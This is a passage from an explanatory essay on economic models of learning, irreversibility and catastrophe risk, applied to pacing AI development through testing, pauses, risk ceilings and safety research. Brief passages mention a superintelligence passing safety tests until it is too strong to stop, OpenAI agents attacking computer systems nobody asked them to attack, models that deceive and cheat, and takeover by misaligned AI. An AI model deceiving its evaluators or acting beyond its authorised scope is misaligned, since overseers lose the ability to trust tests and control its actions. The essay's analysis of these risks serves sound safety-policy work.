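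For someone with a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion γ, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c at consumption c, so the condition becomes γ < 1. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, Gollier and colleagues let new evidence move the probability of the more harmful case from 50 percent to as much as 70 or as little as 30. The prospect of this evidence reduced use today from 10 units to 4, and to below 2 when people also couldn't remove the substance faster than it decayed. With γ at 1, learning had no effect unless that restriction limited people's choices. With γ at 2 and no restriction, learning increased use today.

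A strong dislike of risk therefore does not always favour caution. The most cautious results of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner came from risk-aversion coefficients of 1.5 and 2. In this model, people with those coefficients would use more of a suspect substance while they waited for the study, provided they could reverse the build-up later.

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply that P > 2A is sufficient for extra caution but not necessary. They argue that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in most realistic cases, and that the exceptions are rather special. The simulation partly supports them. With γ at 2 and an irreversible build-up, a little more learning slightly reduced use at one point, even though P > 2A did not hold. Further learning increased use. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that learning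 favours flexibility more widely than economists had recognised. But it notes that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which in models like this one goes together with a high γ.

Gollier and Treich conclude that the intuition linking more uncertainty to more flexibility has "a weak economic basis". That is fair for pollution and other harms that accumulate, where the outcome depends on preferences that economists can't measure precisely. It doesn't apply to the yes-or-no project, where waiting raised the value from 0 to 8.1 without any assumption about prudence.

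### Adopting a technology sector by sector

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply option value to a technology like generative AI, which every part of the economy can use. Each sector chooses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". After a disaster, sectors that already use the new technology want to switch back, but some cannot.

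They start with a 20 percent chance that there will be a disaster. This is twice the roughly 10 percent they take from the AI Impacts survey, the source of the plane analogy, because they also include misuse that falls short of extinction. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5 percent a year, or after 20 years on average. Each year without one lowers the estimated chance of disaster, μ. By Bayes' rule, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the 5 percent. It drops to about 8 percent after 20 uneventful years and 3 percent after 40.

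If the two technologies suit all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt the new one when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the extra output from adopting now. On the right, μλ is the current yearly chance of disaster, and η, set at one half, is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the value today of what the sector would lose by being stuck, including damage of δ times the new technology's output, where δ runs from 1 in the safest sector to 5 in the most dangerous. The discount rate ρ is 4 percent, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies.

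As μ falls and the new technology pulls ahead, more sectors pass the test, beginning with the safest. Adoption should therefore be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6 percent and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8 percent. After 30 years, the formula puts the new technology in 29 percent of sectors at the lower growth rate and only 14 percent at the higher one.

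Faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, even though a better technology seems worth adopting sooner. This result rests on the assumption that a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster, so faster growth makes being stuck with it more harmful. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a few years' delay hardly matters. The result holds only if the damage is larger than the technology's output. In sectors with smaller damage, faster growth speeds up adoption.

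The size of the effect depends a good deal on the chosen numbers. The new technology grows at 3.8 percent, almost as fast as the discount rate of 4 percent, so a permanent loss counts for 500 times its first year's amount. At 2.6 percent growth, the multiplier is 71. The figure of almost 60 years depends on such an extreme multiplier, though the general case for gradual adoption doesn't.

Private firms would move too quickly because they count only part of the damage. They might also adopt the technology in the wrong sectors first. Filling social media with AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax tailored to each sector could correct this. Where such taxes are impractical, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen would still be better than leaving firms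 alone.

The model depends on learning by waiting, in which news of a disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. The paper defends this assumption on the grounds that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread. It leaves learning by doing, where information comes only from use, to later work. In the slower-growth example, no sector should adopt the technology for the first 18 years, by which time people have lowered their estimate of the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 9 percent.

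## Can we learn how dangerous something is without causing the catastrophe?

People learn about many dangers mainly by exposing themselves to them rather than by waiting, and often their only evidence is that nothing has gone wrong so far.

### What survival shows

Suppose a trial is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a fixed risk p of ruin every time. After n survivals, the probability that it is the dangerous kind falls from one half to

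(1 − p)^n / (1 + (1 − p)^n).

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an activity is dangerous, and that otherwise it carries no risk. If the dangerous version has a one in six risk of catastrophe each time, surviving ten times lowers the probability that the activity is dangerous to 14 percent. If the risk is one in 1,000, ten survivals leave that probability just under 50 percent.

| Risk per trial, if the trials are dangerous | Chance that they are, after 10 survivals | After 100 | After 1,000 | Survivals needed to reach 5% |
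|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 14% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 27% | under 0.01% | 293 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 48% | 27% | 2,943 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 29,443 |

Surviving n trials is good evidence only against per-trial risks larger than about 1/n. Gathering that evidence can also be dangerous. Suppose people start with even odds that an activity is the dangerous kind. To bring that probability down to 5 percent, they have to run so many trials that the dangerous kind would ruin them with a probability of about 95 percent. Their overall chance of ruin at the start is therefore 47 percent.

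Taleb and colleagues call inferring safety from past survival the Russian roulette fallacy. Some people defend modified crops by pointing out that potatoes and tomatoes came to the Old World from the 16th century onwards without causing an environmental disaster. They reply that nobody thinks a giant game of Russian roulette is safe because it didn't kill anyone last time. In their view, even many trials without ruin don't show that the next one is safe, and a lack of harm from changes that affect a whole system is evidence of safety only after a very long history.

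The table supports Taleb and colleagues where the trials are few and the risk is small. Surviving a few dozen species transplants doesn't rule out a risk of one in 1,000. But survival is still evidence, and someone who has survived pulling the trigger of an unfamiliar six-shooter 17 times has good reason to think it is empty. Taleb and colleagues also reason this way when they treat natural variations as practically safe because the earth has survived so many of them. They can consistently accept the long record and reject the short one, but then they are objecting to the number of trials, not to inferring safety from survival.

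When people already know the odds of a gamble, they learn nothing more about those odds by surviving it. If they are sure the revolver holds one bullet and they spin the cylinder each time, the risk on the next pull is still one in six, even after they have survived a hundred pulls. People also learn little about trials that differ from the ones they survived. A walker who has crossed the first ten metres of a frozen lake has little evidence about whether the thinner ice in the middle will hold.

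### Only survivors can look back

Taleb and colleagues add that the earth must have survived all those variations because "otherwise we would not be here". This is true, but it makes the record harder to interpret, since nobody would be here to study it if the earth had not survived.

Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each run ten trials. On half of them the trials are harmless, and on the other half each trial has a one in six chance of killing everybody. About 581 planets survive, and 81 of those ran the dangerous trials. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they are on should put the probability that its trials are dangerous at 81/581, or 14 percent, the same as before.

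Now suppose that the trials are the same on every planet, and that they are equally likely to be harmless everywhere or dangerous everywhere. Then either 1,000 planets survive or about 162 do, and in both cases some people see a perfect record. Some philosophers think people should favour the hypothesis on which more observers like them exist, which again gives a 14 percent probability that the trials are dangerous. Others think the probability stays at 50 percent, because somebody was going to see this record either way. The dispute is unsettled. It matters for natural dangers such as asteroid impacts, where the record covers the whole history of life, and much less for a technology that has been used for only a few years.

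Accidents that leave witnesses avoid the problem. Suppose a dangerous trial has a 1 percent chance of ending in ruin and a further 10 percent chance of a visible near miss, while a harmless trial never produces either. If we recorded only disasters, ten survivals would lower the probability of danger from 50 to 47 percent. If we also recorded near misses, ten trials without either would lower it to 24 percent, and a single near miss would raise it to 100 percent.

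### How people read near misses

People sometimes treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge a manager who had cut corners before the launch of an uncrewed spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck kept a problem caused by a design flaw from ending the mission. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, although the near miss had exposed the flaw.

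In another of their experiments, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or stop and wait. Everyone had the same information about the chance of damage, but those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. This is the mistake of learning from survival when the odds are already known. The danger apparently felt smaller to them, although their estimate of it had not changed.

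How people see a near miss also affects what they do next. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported in 2012 that people took more risk after an event they saw as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. Their cases included hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. The same event can be seen either way, so an organisation that wants to learn from near misses has to ask what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

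### Learning by scaling up

People can also start small, watch for harm and expand only if they find none. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a technology that people learn about both by using it more widely and by waiting. These two ways of learning can depend on each other, since a side effect may become visible only after many people have used a product for many years, and later findings can change how people interpret earlier ones.

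Going slowly is valuable in their model because scale can only go up. Suppose each unit of a technology does 1 worth of good a year if it is sound and 5 worth of harm a year if it is harmful, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful. On average a unit is worth 0.4 a year, so installing all ten possible units at once and running them for ten years seems sensible. But suppose one year of use at any scale reveals whether the technology is harmful.

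| Plan | Value if people can't scale back | Value if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Ten units at once | 40 | 85 |
| One unit for a year, then ten if it is sound | 76.9 | 81.4 |

When people can scale back, they should start at full scale, because they would have only one bad year if the technology proved harmful. When they can't, starting small is worth nearly twice as much as starting at full scale. Waiting a year without using the technology would be better still, at 81, if it were equally informative. But if the harm showed only at full scale, people would learn nothing from starting small, and its value would drop to 36.4, slightly less than that of starting at full scale immediately.

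The harder problem is that the pace is often set by a firm whose interests differ from everyone else's. In the model, the technology is either good or bad for society, and the firm is more willing to gamble on it than society is, because it may capture an outsized share of the gains or escape some of the harm. The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't tell what else it has learned.

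Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now, then uses that path to limit the firm's scale at each date. The limit rises as evidence of safety comes in and never falls, and the firm pays nothing as long as it stays below it.

They prove that no other rule guarantees society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm may have learned and however strongly it favours the gamble. Part of the reason is that the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can't do better than steer the technology directly. If the firm does know more, it may choose to go slower than the ceiling allows. Since the firm is keener on the risk than society is, information that makes the firm hold back is also a good reason for society to want restraint.

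Their other theorem assumes a finite number of possible scales. It shows that, among the rules that offer the best guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit gives the regulator no reason to replace it later, whatever happens. A rule with more complicated charges might look equally good at the start, but at some point the regulator would do better to rewrite it.

These results are strong, but the guarantee is only as good as the regulator's own best plan. If the regulator badly underestimates the danger, the ceiling will be too high, and a firm that shares the mistake will go up to it. The model also has only one firm, and harm in it is a running loss, so a bad technology makes every later period worse but never ends the process. Koh and Sanguanmoo deliberately leave out work that makes the technology safer, though they explain how to add it. They don't say where the limits should be, who should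 set them or how to enforce them.

They write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. A few generations of AI without significant harm can't rule out a risk as high as one in 100. What people learned by examining the systems is a better argument, because it doesn't depend on the absence of harm alone.

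### Exploring a world with traps

Starting small works if mistakes stay small. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, 2021) studies learners that can't count on this. It considers agents that learn by trial and error and whose performance is guaranteed to eventually approach the best achievable in any of an enormous class of possible worlds.

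To meet this standard, an agent has to keep trying new actions, including any that turn out to be traps, because an untried action might lead to something better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning unable to cause the events it would need to explore. The proof assumes, roughly, that the agent never reaches a state so good that nothing could improve on it. Much of machine learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake.

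The theorem applies to a learner that must match the best possible performance in every world it might be in, so it doesn't show that all learning is fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter also describe an agent that only tries to do as well as a mentor and leaves the exploring to the mentor.

Limiting the number of mistakes isn't enough when a single one can be fatal. Theorists usually measure a learner's "regret", or how much worse it does than it could have done. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that standard methods often have regret proportional to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, that gap is so large that a guarantee based on it rules out almost nothing.

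In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell score each round by the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe. They multiply these chances together, as one would to find the chance of surviving repeated gambles. The learner can ask a mentor what to do, but should do so only rarely.

In general, they find, a learner must either keep asking for help at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can do much better if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and if the learner can apply what the mentor tells it in one situation to similar ones. Then, as the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which it asks for help can approach zero, and so can the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

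Learning from a mentor works for a trainee surgeon or a factory robot, where somebody already knows which actions are fatal. There may be no such mentor for a technology that nobody has used before. The learner can then copy people's existing caution, but they can't tell it which actions are fatal.

### Testing before the launch

A good test can take the place of a mentor. Bostrom adds tests to his model in which developers pause once they have a system they could launch. In this version, they don't know how dangerous the system is. The risk of catastrophe from launching it immediately is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, so the average is 50 percent. Safety work then lowers the risk, whatever it was at the start.

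Developers run a new test each time this work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. The system fails each test with probability r, its risk at the time. A system with a 20 percent risk therefore passes four times out of five, and one with a 10 percent risk passes nine times out of ten, so a single test is not very informative. The following figures, calculated from these assumptions, show that a run of results is more useful.

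| Number of tests | Risk if the system passed them all | Risk without any test results | Risk if it failed them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 9% | 26% | 47% |
| 5 | 4% | 16% | 31% |

All the systems in a row have had the same amount of safety work, so a fixed launch date would treat them alike. Bostrom's best policy is instead to launch early if a system keeps passing its tests and late if it keeps failing them. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes lowers the expected risk at launch. The overall gains look small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes to his assumption that tests are rare and weak.

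He stresses that testing has value only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. If developers would launch on the planned date even after five failures, they would be accepting a 31 percent risk that the tests had done nothing to reduce. The tests would also be useless to developers who would keep waiting even after five passes.

The model also depends on the assumptions that running a test is harmless and that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. Hunt and Yampolskiy warn that a superintelligence might behave well until it was too strong to stop, in which case the second assumption could be wrong. If the most dangerous systems passed as often as the safe ones, five passes would leave the risk at 16 percent, the level already reached through safety work alone. If they passed more often, each pass would raise the estimated risk.

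### Catastrophes that start now and appear later

Even a perfect observer can learn too late if the damage takes time to appear. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) consider a quantity that people can raise or lower, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or the number of people infected. If the quantity exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that strikes after a random delay. People can't observe the trigger, so they learn that they crossed the threshold only when the catastrophe strikes.

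They compare this to skating on thin ice. The first crack is the trigger, and the ice gives way later. The harm depends on how far the skater is from shore when the ice gives way, so turning back in time can reduce it.

Their key concept is the "legacy of the past", the probability that people have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't struck yet. Once people stop raising the quantity, the legacy falls with each year that passes without a catastrophe, much as the chance of disaster does in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If there is a 20 percent chance that a past increase crossed the threshold, and the catastrophe would follow after an average delay of 30 years, the legacy is still 8 percent after 30 years without one. If there were no delay, the legacy would be zero as soon as the increase ended without a catastrophe.

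The timing of an increase therefore matters as well as its size. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, compare two groups that have reached the same level of accumulated activity. The first did most of it long ago and has done little since, so its survival is good evidence that it hasn't crossed the threshold. The second did most of it recently, so its survival is almost no evidence of that. The two groups should choose differently from now on, even though their totals are the same.

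Liski and Salanié prove that even people who suspect a catastrophe is already under way should not always become more careful. They compare the level of the quantity at which people would stop experimenting if they knew they hadn't triggered a catastrophe with the level they would aim for if they knew one was coming.

If the level to aim for before a certain catastrophe is higher, which happens when retreating would do little to reduce the damage, people should keep raising the quantity until

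marginal gain = a/(a + r) × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′].

Here π is the legacy, a is the yearly rate at which a triggered catastrophe strikes, and r is the discount rate. D is the damage, D′ is the extra damage from each additional unit, and h is the chance, per unit of increase, that a further small increase crosses the threshold. People mostly worry about setting off the catastrophe when π is low and about making it worse when π is high. In the latter case, they have less reason to hold back if each extra unit adds little damage. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In one of their pandemic simulations, a planner who puts economic output first lets infections level off at 50 if the legacy is zero and at up to 110 as it approaches certainty. In a simple model of a carbon budget, a planner whose legacy is above a critical level never stops emitting, and so is bound to trigger the catastrophe.

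If retreating would greatly reduce the damage, the advice reverses. People who fear they have crossed the threshold should pull back quickly and return to the old level once enough time has passed without a catastrophe. In a simulation that gives more weight to saving lives, infections start at 230, fall during a full lockdown and later climb back to 230. A higher legacy makes this lockdown longer.

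Both results assume that people can't disarm a catastrophe after triggering it or change how soon it strikes. They also assume that the further people go without crossing the threshold, the more likely it is to lie just ahead. The fatalistic case is more worrying for anyone concerned with ruin, because a skater who will die however close they are to shore gains nothing by turning back. But the argument for carrying on would be much weaker if the skater could use the delay before the ice breaks to lay planks on it.

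### Tying the hands of later decision-makers

With delays like these, a government may doubt its own future judgement as well as the present evidence. It could impose a cap that, unlike an adaptive speed limit, nobody can adjust for a fixed period, whatever people learn. Switzerland, for instance, voted in 2017 to ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops for four years.

Louise Guillouet and David Martimort have reached different conclusions about such caps as they have developed their model. In all versions, people benefit from an activity that accumulates. Once the total passes an unknown tipping point, the chance of an irreversible catastrophe jumps. If people would notice immediately that they had passed it, they would have no reason to depart from their original plan, so a cap could only do harm. If they wouldn't notice, they might plan to restrain themselves later and then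 change their minds.

Guillouet and Martimort (2019), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, concluded that a fixed cap is never the best response to this problem, because it means refusing to act on useful information. In a revised paper with the same main title, Martimort and Guillouet (2020) found that a cap can be the best response if people are unlikely to pass the tipping point early on. People are then tempted to start with a high level of activity, which an early cap prevents.

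*Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), the newest version, models a succession of governments for whom the tipping point is either already behind them or a known distance ahead. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe after crossing it is 2 percent, and people start with even odds that they have crossed it. After 50 years without a catastrophe, that chance should fall to 27 percent. But in the model, each new government starts again from a fixed belief and ignores the evidence from those years.

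In this model, a government that is too pessimistic does too much of the risky activity, for much the same reason as Liski and Salanié's fatalistic planner. It believes the tipping point is probably behind it, so holding back seems to protect very little. Guillouet and Martimort prove that a brief early cap improves matters in this case, provided the possible tipping point ahead is either very close or very far away. If governments are too optimistic instead, the same formula can give a minimum level of activity. A cap chosen simply because caution seems safer could therefore move activity in the wrong direction.

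The case for a rigid cap thus depends on later decision-makers using evidence badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator keeps track of everything it has learned, so it has no reason to limit its own future choices. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that independent agencies with long horizons, or laws that require governments to keep learning, would reduce the need for rigid caps.

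## How much does it help to slow down and work on safety?

Slowing down a dangerous activity gives people more time to make it safer, but it can also mean spending more time in danger. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares AI development to a climbing expedition in which every day high on the mountain and every stretch climbed is dangerous. A slower team climbs the same stretches but spends more days on the mountain, so it is safer only if it uses the extra days to make the climb less dangerous.

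### Danger by the day and danger by the step

The danger of each day on the mountain is a state hazard and the danger of each stretch is a step hazard, a distinction that Bostrom drew in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose a technology develops through several levels and people spend tᵢ years at level i. If hᵢ is the state hazard per year at that level and kᵢ is the step hazard of the advance that follows, the cumulative hazard is

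H = (h₁t₁ + h₂t₂ + …) + (k₁ + k₂ + …).

Speed affects only the first bracket. Suppose that three levels have state hazards of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent a year, that each advance adds 0.03, and that the danger ends after the third advance.

| Years at each level | Total state hazard | Total step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.09 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.09 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 36% |

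Going from five years per level to ten therefore raises the risk by 13 percentage points if people do nothing else. To offset that increase, they would have to use the extra time to cut the hazards by about 40 percent on average.

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner apply this accounting to economic growth in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). It implies that faster growth brings dangerous technologies sooner but also gets people past them sooner. Growth could also help because richer people have more to lose, as in Jones's model, and so have more reason to spend on safety. If they do, faster growth also makes them well protected sooner.

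The case for speed assumes that the danger ends, or at least falls, once people are past the dangerous levels. If the technology in the example still carried a hazard of 3 percent a year after the third advance, the risk over the first fifty years would be 73 percent if each level lasted five years and 65 percent if each lasted ten, because the faster society would reach the worst level earlier and spend more of that time there.

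It also assumes that hurrying doesn't make the steps more dangerous. Gan, citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner, warns that hazard could rise more than proportionally with speed. If the hazard of each step in the example doubles whenever people go twice as fast, the risk is 38 percent at one year per level and 33 percent at ten years per level. It is lowest at about three and a half years per level.

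Finally, protection has to come from growth itself. If it comes mainly from years of research, faster progress leaves less time to build it. People who want to slow AI down believe this is the case now.

### Proposals to slow AI down

In August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter about pacing AI development, a forecasting group published the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It sets out four options for the American government:

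- Pause all improvement of the most advanced models, for instance by making companies use all their computing power, or "compute", to serve customers.
- Make companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research.
- Let companies use AI models for AI research only if those models finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Cap the risk itself, for example at 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by independent assessors with access to the company.

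The group recommends starting with the simplest option and moving towards the last, which it considers best if done well. A cap on risk rewards companies for anything that makes them safer, including withdrawing a model that misbehaves. But companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. A minimum for safety research is also hard to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. The group proposes making companies publish nearly all of the research, so that using it to build stronger models gives them no advantage over competitors.

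The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight-hours. The group doubts that companies could easily reduce the risk even to 1 percent a month during a period of very rapid change.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

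Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those problems directly, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that time would still matter if AI systems did most of the safety research.

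Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects the single-gamble picture. He writes that the size of the risk from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, unlike a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He still considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, and proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

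Anthropic has voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The 14-day wait may grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

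Amodei is right that the odds aren't fixed, but that isn't enough to estimate how much a year of safety work would change them. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, and builds a model around that unknown.

### What a year's pause could do

In Gan's model, the hazard rate at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves both kinds of hazard, and it keeps doing so for every later, stronger model.

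Gan takes the numbers from an example by the AI Futures Project. The example covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it is better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control, which is equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The group guesses that a cap on risk could lower the chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

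Gan treats that regime as a one-year pause at the start, with safety research continuing as usual, and calculates that the research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. Over the year, this multiplies the later hazard by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds only 0.018, because the first model is much less dangerous than the last. The total hazard is about 0.51, which corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

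The 40 percent is therefore a guess that Gan put into the model, so it isn't evidence that a pause would work. The calculation is more useful for seeing what happens if the research is better or worse than that guess requires. The following figures use the same formula and keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

| Later hazard removed by each month of research | Risk after a one-year pause at the start |
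|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 2.1% | 67% |
| 4.2% | 57% |
| 8.3% | 40% |
| 15.8% | 17% |

An early pause does little harm even if the research is useless, and it can help a great deal if the research is good. This is a strong argument for pausing early if the initial danger really is so low.

The AI Futures Project's 75 percent is also much higher than other estimates. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers, which had medians of 5 to 10 percent. Those figures cover much longer periods than 18 months, which makes the 75 percent look even more extreme. If going at full speed carried a 10 percent risk and research were as productive as in Gan's main case, the same pause would lower the risk to about 4 percent.

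### Is an early month worth more than a late one?

The benefit of a short delay depends on how much danger lies ahead. Let A be the cumulative hazard still to come, m the share of it that a month of research removes, and w the hazard from standing still for that month. The month is worth

m × A − w.

At the start of Gan's scenario, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117, so pausing for a month lowers the risk from 75 to 72 percent. Just before the end, a month's pause would raise the risk to about 86 percent, because hardly any danger lies ahead and pausing means keeping a very dangerous model for longer. With the usual amount of safety research, a delay stops being worthwhile just before the end of the sixteenth month.

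By the same formula, a six-week pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to about 70.5 percent. This roughly indicates what delays like Anthropic's could achieve, although the scenario starts from a more advanced stage of AI and involves a delay of the whole frontier, not of one company.

The AI Futures Project favours slowing down late, arguing that going too fast is more dangerous then and that smarter AI systems can do more useful safety research. Bostrom's advice to pause just before deployment rests partly on the same hope about safety research. Both could be right if the late system is safe to keep while people study it, but in Gan's scenario even operating it is dangerous.

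Gan also tests what happens when late research is better. The pause lasts a year, and the lab moves the compute it had used to develop stronger models into safety research. If knowledge keeps its value, starting the pause immediately is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Starting immediately is still best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half the knowledge becomes useless as AI advances but research doesn't improve, waiting about two months is best, though the gain is negligible. A long wait helps only when research improves threefold and half the knowledge is lost. In that case, starting after nine months is best and lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

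Even in that case, waiting nine months gains only three percentage points. People would also need to recognise the right moment while AI was improving very quickly, and in the scenario, three quarters of the danger of going at full speed falls in the last three months.

### A ceiling and a deadline

Governments might want to promise limits on both danger and delay. Gan calls the first a risk ceiling and the second a development deadline. The ceiling in the scenario is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6 percent each. The deadline allows each stage of development to arrive at most a year late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

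These promises can conflict. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers therefore have to halve the hazard almost six times. If all compute went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan fitted to the 40 percent guess. (Using all the compute instead of the usual 5 percent makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns.) The work takes at least 17.2 months, and the deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30. Productivity must therefore be at least

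17.2/30 ≈ 0.57

of the fitted value. If it is lower, no plan can keep both promises. At half the fitted value, for example, the work would take more than 34 months.

This minimum is too low, because a lab that uses all its compute for safety never develops anything. Gan shows that one plan works if productivity is at least 0.69. The lab does only safety research for a year, then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, so after the year's delay this path takes an eighth of the lab's compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Customers also go without service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any plan works.

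With better evidence, the promises could be kept at a smaller loss to customers. If regulators knew that productivity was at least the fitted value, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss would need only seven and a half months of safety research at the start, and customers would lose about 4 percent of five-year value.

The required productivity also depends on how the full-speed risk compares with the ceiling. Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion when the full-speed risk is lower, so the minimum stays at 0.57. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 10 percent, the minimum would be only about 0.21.

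A monthly ceiling on the hazard does little to limit the total risk, because a hazard of exactly 0.0492 every month for 30 months adds up to 1.476, or a 77 percent risk, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's plan has a much lower total risk because its hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

### When the research achieves little

If safety research produces no protection, a steady slowdown raises the risk in Gan's model, as the accounting of state and step hazard implies. Requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would stretch development from 18 months to 30 and raise the risk from 75 to about 80 percent. Making companies do their research with older models would raise it to about 92 percent, because that rule slows progress most near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous.

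A complete pause at the start can lower the risk if the supply of compute keeps growing in the meantime, because the lab then resumes with more compute and passes through the dangerous stages faster. In the scenario, a year's pause lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even though nobody learns anything. But this assumes that faster progress doesn't make each step more dangerous. The AI Futures Project fears the opposite after an international agreement breaks down, because companies could suddenly use all their idle compute to advance very quickly.

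Gan compares the rules across ten versions of how safety research might work. Minimum shares of compute lower the risk by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause that moves compute into safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The effect of the rule about older models ranges from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase. So the details of a slowdown matter a good deal, and the more reliable rules put people to work on safety early. All the rules assume that companies comply and that inspectors can tell safety research from capability research, a distinction the AI Futures Project thinks will be very difficult to make.

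### The climber who asks for chalk

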